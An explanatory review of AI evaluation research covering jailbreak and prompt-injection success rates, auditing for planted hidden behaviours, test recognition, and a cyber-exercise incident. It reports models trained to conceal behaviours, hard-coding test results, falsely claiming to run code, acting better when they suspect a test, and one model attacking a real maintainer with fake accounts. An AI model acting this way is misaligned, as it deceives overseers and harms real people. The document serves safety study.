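A smaller experiment came closer to what a tester would want to know. The researchers collected at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 questions, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a key term for the substance. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful reply were off by 0.17 on average, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three out of four cases. The forecasts are useful but not precise, and a million replies is a lot to collect. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting fewer by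 stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest.

They also calculated the chance of at least one failure if the model answered each question in a collection once. This chance could be high even when no single question had a high elicitation probability. With samples of 1,000 questions, the forecasts of this chance were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for forecasts using the bell curve.

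Another experiment involved no attacker. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various personalities and jobs, such as sales or medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average forecasting error for the riskiest system prompt was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The gap was smaller, 0.14 compared with 0.18, on questions where no system prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

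### Where the forecasts stop working

The method assumes that the prompts in the test and those in real use differ only in number. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who write many questions in advance and don't change them in response to the replies. An adaptive attacker does change them, which shifts the distribution of prompts, so their hundredth attempt may be far more dangerous than the worst of 100 prompts written in advance. A forecast from a fixed prompt suite estimates the risk from many more prompts of the same kind. That estimate could be accurate for those prompts and still far too low for a skilled attacker.

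Even without adaptation, a sample may miss a whole category of dangerous prompts. If one user in 100,000 writes in a style that gets past the model's training, a sample of 1,000 prompts will probably include none in that style, and the danger won't show up in the ten highest scores. The line also depends on only ten points, so a different sample can give quite a different forecast. The method doesn't supply a margin of error.

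Jones and colleagues tested predictions for collections of requests up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but they didn't have the resources to test this. In the red-teaming experiments, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so for collections that were larger relative to the sample.

A search for the worst prompt can miss weaknesses too, and it may find a prompt so strange that no user would send it. But forecasts can help guide a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many questions from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, they were right 79% of the time.

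### Success by number of attempts in current models

Some developers now report attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had done this for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

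The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 includes results from Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, which reuses 1,804 attacks from public competitions. The table shows the percentage chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
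| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and attacks on most of the others succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. The test conditions differed, because the Claude models ran with filters that pass some requests to an older model, while the other companies' models ran as the public gets them, with or without extra safeguards.

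Fable 5.1 failed in only five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be between about 0.02% and 0.16%. Even the top of that range is well below the rates for the other two models, but the estimate applies only to this collection of old attacks.

Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from experience. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows how both versions performed against models with extended thinking and with probes, which are safeguards that inspect what an agent reads for injected instructions.

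| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that succeeded | Earlier attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

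The earlier attacker failed in more than 99% of its attempts against Opus 5 but succeeded at least once in more than a quarter of the scenarios. Its successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, since they occurred in 11 rather than the roughly 22 expected if they had been spread evenly.

In the other 29 scenarios, Opus 5 withstood all 200 attempts in each. Even taken at face value, 200 failed attempts in one scenario leave an upper bound of 1.5% on the chance that the next attempt works. The stronger attacker then succeeded in all 29. The earlier attacker might eventually have succeeded in some of them with more attempts, but its results did not show that another attacker would succeed in 18% of attempts. Opus 5 also looked more resistant than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less resistant against the stronger one.

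Fable 5.1's results in these tests mostly reflect the behavior of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter for cyber-attacks redirected many requests to it. When the stronger attacker faced Fable 5.1 without probes, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Dividing 3 by 2,826 gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the success rate, but only for requests that the filter left with Fable 5.1, which may be the less dangerous ones.

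In a similar test of computer use without probes, Fable 5.1 failed in two of 2,800 attempts, or 0.07%. The two failures were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in two of the 14 scenarios, or 14%. Opus 5 failed five times, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore failed less often per attempt but in more scenarios, although Anthropic considers a difference of this size in the per-attempt rates indistinguishable from chance.

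Anthropic has released two newer models since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

Anthropic calls the conditions of the Shade tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact situation they will face, and every extra attempt makes it more likely that someone notices. That is a strong reason not to treat the success rate after 200 attempts as the risk to a single company whose staff watch for attacks. Detection offers less protection when an attacker spreads the attempts over thousands of inboxes, because each recipient sees only one email.

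## Finding behaviours that ordinary prompts do not reveal

Tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection start with a harm the tester has already chosen, such as help with fraud or an agent leaking files, so the tester knows what to ask for and what a failure looks like. A tester looking for a hidden behaviour may not know either of these things.

Two of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted in their AuditBench models appear only in particular situations. One makes a model give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. The other makes a model put encoded messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data. A suite of 1,000 prompts could easily include neither situation, and repeating those prompts wouldn't reveal either behaviour.

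A judge that scores one reply at a time can't detect a behaviour that shows only in the difference between replies, even if the prompt triggers it. For example, a model might praise a plan because an Anthropic researcher wrote it. The praise looks harmless by itself, so the tester has to send the same plan under another name and compare the replies.

Asking the model directly is unreliable, because training can teach a model to deny what it does. Confessions can also be false. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the internal activity of their models to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

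### How AuditBench works

The 56 AuditBench models come from Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, with four versions for each of the 14 planted behaviours.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. Both methods taught the models the behaviour, but many of them readily disclosed it when asked.

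To make the models less likely to confess their planted behaviours when questioned, the researchers used an automated attacker to draw out confessions, then had another language model rewrite those replies to reveal nothing. Half of the models trained only on the rewritten replies, as examples to follow. The others also trained on the original confessions, as examples to avoid, and confessed less often. All 56 models still showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did.

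Claude Haiku 4.5 served as the investigator agent, a language model that questions another to find out how it misbehaves. It could write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

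This scoring is generous because the agent gets credit even if its nine other guesses are wrong. A company auditing a real model would have to check all ten without knowing the right answer in advance. The scoring can also be too strict, since Llama has its own quirks and the agent gets no credit for finding them.

### What extra tools added

Besides ordinary chat, the agent could receive one of 12 additional tools. Three of them change how the target model produces text:

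- With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the reply and the model continues from there.
- With user sampling, the model writes the next message from the user, which may reveal what kinds of conversations it saw in training.
- With text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text outside any chat.

Each of these tools also had a version in which a helper model writes many varied inputs, runs them and gives the agent the results. Five other tools work on the model's internal activity. Some translate that activity into words or labelled features, and others change it to steer the model's replies.

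The last tool was a set of transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri turns short instructions, called seeds, into long conversations that test how a model behaves. The researchers ran its 106 seeds on each model and gave the agent the 50 transcripts that Petri had rated most concerning or bizarre.

The table shows how often the agent identified the behaviour with some of these tools.

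| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with many generated inputs | 51.6% |
| User sampling with many generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Text completion with many generated inputs | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

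The agent reliably detected models that flattered users, promoted themselves or tried to form an emotional bond, because they did so in ordinary chat. It also identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. These models rarely admitted to their behaviour but did not otherwise hide it. A fixed prompt suite might draw out the same replies, but a judge that checks only for help with harmful requests would not flag them.

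The Petri transcripts helped the agent identify some behaviours but made it worse at identifying others. It identified a model's habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But its success on animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Petri's default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. The 30.9% therefore measures the effect of giving this agent transcripts on mostly unrelated topics, not how well Petri works with seeds written for the purpose.

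Text completion raised the success rate only when the helper model wrote the inputs. When the agent had to write them, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs. The helper also collected many replies at once, and tool output didn't count towards the 25,000-token limit. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the variety of the prompts and how much from their number. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is also a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the tools without help.

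### Where the gain came from

The rise to 58.0% came almost entirely from the models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Among these, text completion with generated inputs succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models with the weaker training against confession, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. With the stronger training, it still succeeded in 82.6%. Each of the four training combinations has the same number of models, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies that the tool succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on demonstrations.

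The gain nearly vanished for models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession. For these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the results worse.

This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar documents when it continues plain text. The tool may then reveal what those documents said without anyone seeing the model misbehave. A model that learned a bad behaviour in ordinary training is unlikely to have been trained on thousands of documents about it. Sheshadri and colleagues don't claim to know which of the four combinations best resembles a real model, so the 58.0% is a poor estimate of how often an audit of a real model would succeed.

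Tools that read or change a model's internal activity showed a similar pattern. On average, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group of models and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points for those trained more strongly against confessing. They made a large difference in individual cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, ordinary chat succeeded in one of 16 runs. Adding activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, raised this to 14.

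The agent sometimes had the evidence but still failed to identify the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more and more cheerful during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this change directly, but agents mistook it for ordinary flattery.

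### Training an investigator

Haiku 4.5 had no special training for this work. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigator agents for the narrower task of finding a prompt that produces a behaviour the tester has described.

In the simplest version, the goal is to make the target model give one particular reply. Training has three stages:

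1. Send the target many ordinary prompts and record its replies. Then train the investigator to work backwards, predicting the prompt from the reply.
2. Let the investigator suggest several prompts for a desired reply. Calculate how likely the target is to give that reply to each prompt, and train the investigator to prefer the prompts with higher probabilities.
3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

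Write *P(y | x)* for the probability that the target gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *I(x | y)* for the probability that the earlier investigators would have suggested *x*. The score in the third stage is

log *P(y | x)* − *w* × log *I(x | y)*,

where *w* sets the strength of the penalty. Two prompts may work equally well, but the one that earlier investigators were less likely to suggest gets the higher score.

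Without the penalty, investigators often settled on asking the target to repeat the desired text. This produces the text, but it mainly shows that the target can copy. In later rounds, investigators found other approaches, such as using a heading or summary that leads naturally to the desired text.

For a behaviour described in general terms, the investigator first writes a reply that would fit the description, then looks for a prompt likely to produce it. Li and colleagues report success rates of 85% for drawing out false statements and over 80% for unusual behaviours based on a psychology manual. On a set of harmful requests from AdvBench, the rates were 100% for Llama-3.1 8B and 98% for Llama-3.3 70B.

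These models are old, but the method still has the advantage that one trained investigator can suggest prompts for a new description without a separate search. Someone has to write that description, though, so the method doesn't solve the problem of not knowing what to look for.

### The propensity bound

If a behaviour appears only once in 100,000 replies, an investigator's first few hundred attempts will probably all score zero, so it has nothing to learn from. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the research lab Transluce's work, Schwettmann describes a solution called the propensity bound. It takes replies from a second model that shows the behaviour more readily, then corrects for how unlikely the target model is to give those replies.

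Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the formula. Let *Q(y | x)* be the probability that the second model, known as the proposal model, gives reply *y*. Let *S(x, y)* be the judge's score, which is 0 if the reply fits the description completely and negative if it doesn't, and let *λ* be the weight of that score. Then

bound(*x*) = the average, over replies *y* from the proposal model, of ( *λS(x, y)* + log *P(y | x)* − log *Q(y | x)* ).

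The bound can never exceed the following quantity for the real target:

log ( the average, over replies *y* from the target, of exp( *λS(x, y)* ) ) ≥ bound(*x*).

The average on the left can be estimated from the proposal model's replies by weighting each one by *P(y | x)* / *Q(y | x)*, which corrects for how much more or less often the proposal model gives that reply. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so averaging the logarithms of the weighted values gives the bound.

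The term exp( *λS(x, y)* ) equals 1 for a reply that fully fits the description and is close to 0 for one that falls well short. Burzyński and colleagues used scores from −100 to 0 and a *λ* of 1.1, so a reply only 10 points short of a perfect score had a weight of about 0.00002. With settings like these, the average is close to the elicitation probability for a perfect score, though a smaller *λ* gives partial matches more weight. Transluce accordingly describes the result, in its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, as a lower bound on "how often and how much" replies meet the description.

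The proposal model supplies examples of the behaviour from the start. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the target's log probability for one of these examples from −40 to −30. The target will still almost never give that reply, but the investigator's score rises, which shows that the change helped.

A high bound shows that a prompt works, as long as the judge is right and the sample is large enough for a good estimate. For example, a bound of −4.6 means that the average on the left is at least 1%. But a low bound doesn't show that a behaviour is rare. Suppose the target shows the behaviour mainly through two replies, each with a probability of 0.1%. A proposal model that gives each reply half the time produces a bound equivalent to 0.2%, which is correct. A proposal model that always gives the same one of the two produces a bound equivalent to 0.1%. If it always gives a third reply that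 fits the description but that the target gives only once in a billion times, the bound is equivalent to one in a billion.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) discusses the same weakness in a related method. A proposal model has to make the behaviour more common while keeping its different forms in roughly the same proportions as in the original model. Otherwise, a few replies with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

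The bound also applies to one prompt at a time, so it can't show how often users will encounter the behaviour. Schwettmann points out that investigators find situations in which a model might misbehave but don't show how likely those situations are in real use. In one case, a Qwen model encouraged self-harm when a simulated user with anxiety and depression asked it for advice. A developer would want to know about this even without knowing how many users write such messages.

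The bound has had mixed results as a training signal. When Burzyński and colleagues trained a separate investigator for each of several prohibited requests, those using the bound almost always failed, often because the investigator kept refusing to write the prompts. When they trained one investigator on eight requests together, the bound gave the highest success rates of the three methods they compared, including on 39 held-out requests. Results also depended on the settings. In one set of trial runs, a *λ* of 1.1 led to success in about 20% of attempts, while 0.9 and 1.5 led to none. An investigator may therefore find nothing because its training failed.

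### From finding a behaviour to measuring it

Automated searches have also found unwanted behaviours that nobody planted. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about sacrificing one person to save a crowded lifeboat. Other models encouraged self-harm or claimed to have a physical body. Each pattern is a group of similar prompts that lead to the same behaviour, and some patterns share a behaviour, so there are fewer than 1,300 distinct behaviours.

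When the researchers sampled further replies to these prompts, some behaviours appeared in only 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them. These elicitation probabilities are for prompts that a search had selected because they produced the behaviours, so they are weak evidence of how often the behaviours occur in ordinary conversations.

The search also exploited mistakes in the judge's instructions. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People therefore reviewed what the search had found and corrected the judge's labels, and a language model revised the instructions until the judge's labels matched the human ones.

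Once a tester knows which behaviour to look for, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, offer a way to measure it. Petri explores broadly and can go back and change a conversation to see what happens. Bloom takes the description of one behaviour and creates many scenarios to test it, in four stages:

1. An agent studies the description, along with any example transcripts, and explains what the behaviour looks like.
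2. It writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, including details of the situation and the user.
3. It acts out each scenario with the target model, playing the user and any tools that the model calls.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the results.

Bloom normally reports the share of conversations that score at least 7. Each run creates new scenarios, so a developer can't simply train the model on a published list. But two runs won't use exactly the same questions. The results also depend on the description and settings, so Gupta and colleagues ask people to report these with the scores. Bloom can also use fixed prompts when exact comparisons matter more.

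To test Bloom, the researchers used system prompts to give Claude models ten unusual behaviours, then compared them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one. The test was easier than AuditBench because Bloom received a description of each behaviour, and the altered models had not been trained to conceal it.

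The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked 40 conversations much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86. The results also depended on which model conducted the conversations. When testing for increasing cheerfulness, GPT-5 found a gap of only one point between the altered and ordinary versions, while other models found a gap of about six. A low Bloom score can therefore mean that the interviewing model was bad at bringing out the behaviour. It can also mean that the target recognised the test.

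### Limited fine-tuning

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model to show the suspected behaviour instead of searching for a prompt that triggers it. They expect the model to learn the behaviour more easily if it already has the tendency.

The tester collects a few hundred obvious examples of the behaviour and trains the model on them, but allows only a small, random share *p* of its adjustable parameters to change. A judge then scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. Since some behaviours are harder to learn than others, the tester divides this score by the score after training with all the adjustable parameters:

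recovered elicitability = score with share *p* / score with all parameters.

The tester compares the result with that of a similar model thought not to have the behaviour, or with results for unrelated behaviours in the same model. The choice of *p* matters because every model learns the behaviour if too many parameters can change, and none does if too few can.

Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their replies. One left out warnings about obvious dangers. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten questioning techniques, including prefilling, could not distinguish the models from their controls. After training with 5% of the parameters, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control.

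They then trained each of the five models on each of the five behaviours. Four models learned their own hidden behaviour almost fully with 5% of the parameters, but not the other four behaviours. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished. None of the five models learned this easily, including the one that already did it, so learning a behaviour slowly doesn't prove that a model lacks it.

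The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the parameters could change. These models had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession. Haiku 4.5's extra tools had barely helped with the Llama versions trained this way. The training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. For the model that opposed AI regulation, they were examples of dismissing internal safety checks and calling for faster releases of advanced models. The two results don't show which method would do better in a real audit, because Kane and colleagues knew which topic to test for each model and had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, while Haiku had to work out the topic.

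The strongest evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. Training with 15% to 25% of the parameters was enough to make Gemma express strong distress in single replies, but was not enough to do the same in two models from other developers. Gemma also needed fewer parameters to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek or keep mentioning birds.

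In another experiment, Kane and colleagues used a finding from *WeirdChat* that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters, its score for this behaviour reached 64% of the score from full training. The scores for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the prompt search hadn't found in this model, stayed at 0. These results fit the idea that the model already had a tendency to invent results, but false claims about code may also be easier to learn than angry outbursts. Testing a similar model without the tendency would help decide between these explanations.

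Limited fine-tuning requires the tester to suspect a behaviour and supply examples of it. It doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, and nobody has measured how often it gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. It also changes the model, so a positive result doesn't show the original model misbehaving. It would be most useful for choosing which behaviours justify an extensive search for prompts.

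### How realistic planted behaviours are

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually add them at the end of training, with a small amount of training on a single topic, which can leave clear traces in a model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of AuditBench.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven methods, one of which worked the quirk into the data from a normal training stage. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with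 four tools that read or change the models' internal activity.

How easily the tools found a quirk varied greatly with the training method. Quirks worked into normal training were often harder to find than those added afterwards. Quirks were usually much harder still to find when researchers copied them to a new model by training it on replies from a model that already had them. Otherwise, no training method was consistently the easiest or hardest across quirks, tools and types of model. A tool's success on one set of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that it will work on other planted behaviours, let alone on those that arise naturally.

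These models had only about a billion parameters, and the experiment didn't compare agents that question a model through chat. Its results therefore cast more doubt on tools that read internal activity than on the success rates for prompting. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), models trained on documents scored clearly lower than other models on a measure of how natural their internal activity looks, which is another reason for caution about such models.

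Planted behaviours can also be unrealistically hard to find. The AuditBench models were specially trained not to disclose them, but a model that picks up a behaviour by accident may have no tendency to deny it. The behaviours in *WeirdChat* were hard to find because few prompts triggered them, and many were obvious once they appeared. A success rate measured on AuditBench could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for a real model.

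Real models also lack a version known to be free of the behaviour, which many experiments rely on. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Fornasiere and colleagues question whether such a clean version exists, since a model goes through several stages of training and may pick up a behaviour in any of them. Researchers trained activation oracles to read an ordinary model's internal activity before using them on altered versions of it. Limited fine-tuning often needs a clean model for comparison too. If every available version has the same tendency, comparing them may show nothing.

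Another option is to create the conditions in which bad behaviour might develop and see what the model learns. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), Anthropic trained a large model in 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards or had already occurred. In simulated tests, the model later tried to escape its restricted environment, avoid monitoring and interfere with its own reward. This method is closer to how a fault might develop by accident than training a model on descriptions of the fault. But nobody chose exactly what the model would learn, so an investigator's findings can't be scored against a complete list of what it learned.

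## Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. The measured failure rate will then be too low, even if the tester chose the right behaviour to look for and ran thousands of samples.

Hand-written scenarios often contain clues that they are tests. The people and companies have stock names, the inbox holds only emails that matter to the plot, and a chance to misbehave turns up just after the model learns that someone plans to replace it. The openly alarming phrases in lists of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, are also clues.

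To see how recognition affects a score, let *t* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *a* its failure rate in those runs, and *u* its failure rate in the others. Then

measured rate = *t* × *a* + ( 1 − *t* ) × *u*.

If real tasks rarely look like tests, the failure rate in use will be close to *u*, the rate when the model suspects nothing. Suppose *u* is 10% and the model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test. If it recognises the test 2% of the time, the measured rate is 9.8%. If a later version recognises the test 90% of the time, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, even though the model would behave the same in use.

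Recognising a test can make models seem harder to manipulate than they are only if they can tell tests from real use, do so without being asked, and change their behaviour as a result. Asking a model whether it is being tested provides evidence only about the first condition.

### Telling tests from real use

Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models, when asked, could classify transcripts as tests or real use well above chance, as reported in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). Their accuracy depends on the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clues in the task itself from clues in the simulated users and tools around it.

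The researchers began with records of staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised the tasks and had a modified version of Petri, the automated auditor, re-enact them with a simulated user and simulated tools. They also ran scenarios in which the model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

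The researchers then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. On ordinary coding tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at picking out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were so high. This means the simulation was fairly convincing, but the models could still recognise a test from the task itself.

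It is hard to keep a model from recognising a test when testers want to study situations that seldom occur in ordinary work. Recognition doesn't always make the test invalid, though. If the same task would also make the model suspect a test in real use, its behaviour in the test may still be a good guide to its behaviour in real use.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a distinction between tests and real use inside six open models. They compared the models' internal activity on 16 pairs of short prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the average difference to score other prompts. At each model's best layer, a benchmark prompt scored as more test-like than a real user's message more than 70% of the time. Benchmark prompts and users' messages also differ in subject and style, so the score may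 partly reflect those differences.

### Remarks that nobody asked for

A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so Souly and colleagues also counted unprompted remarks about being tested in their research scenarios. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and the pre-release Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. These counts include passing and hypothetical mentions, and the models often then treated the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

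A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When AISI asked after the conversation, Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Anyone who counted only these remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

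A model's internal activity might reveal that it has recognised a test even when it doesn't say so. To check this, Donnelly and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer when it took a prompt for a test, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then measured how well three kinds of tools could predict the sign from the model's earlier internal activity. The best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one set, none was clearly better than chance.

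The sign is an imperfect indicator that the model has recognised a test. With a system prompt that encouraged the trained habit, it appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of HarmBench's harmful requests. It appeared mostly in response to exam-like formats, so the experiment provides less evidence about whether the tools could detect a model's suspicion that someone is testing its morals.

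### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Testing the third claim requires changing whether the model recognises a test while keeping the task the same. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this by altering the internal activity of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Strengthening the signal for testing lowered the model's self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the rate of words about testing from 0.8% to 5.2%. Suppressing the signal left the score nearly unchanged.

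These results suggest that this model behaves better when it suspects a test, but that such suspicions had little effect on its original score, perhaps because it rarely suspected a test before the intervention. The intervention may also have disrupted the model in other ways. In a similar experiment, Heidari and colleagues found that strong changes to internal activity could make a model return empty replies. Testing an equally strong change unrelated to test recognition would help show whether recognising a test caused the drop in self-preservation.

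Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

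### Replaying a real attack

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyber-attacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

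Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have attacked because it believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's actions.

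Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers asked it separately, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person once there were about four additions. When they then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. It sometimes cited the year, 2026. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They think Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning" to complete its task. If so, its belief in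 a simulation was partly an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. However, its answers to separate questions may not show what it believed while working.

### Better behaviour or better recognition

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the summary of earlier work described failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason models gave for not going through with an attack.

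| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
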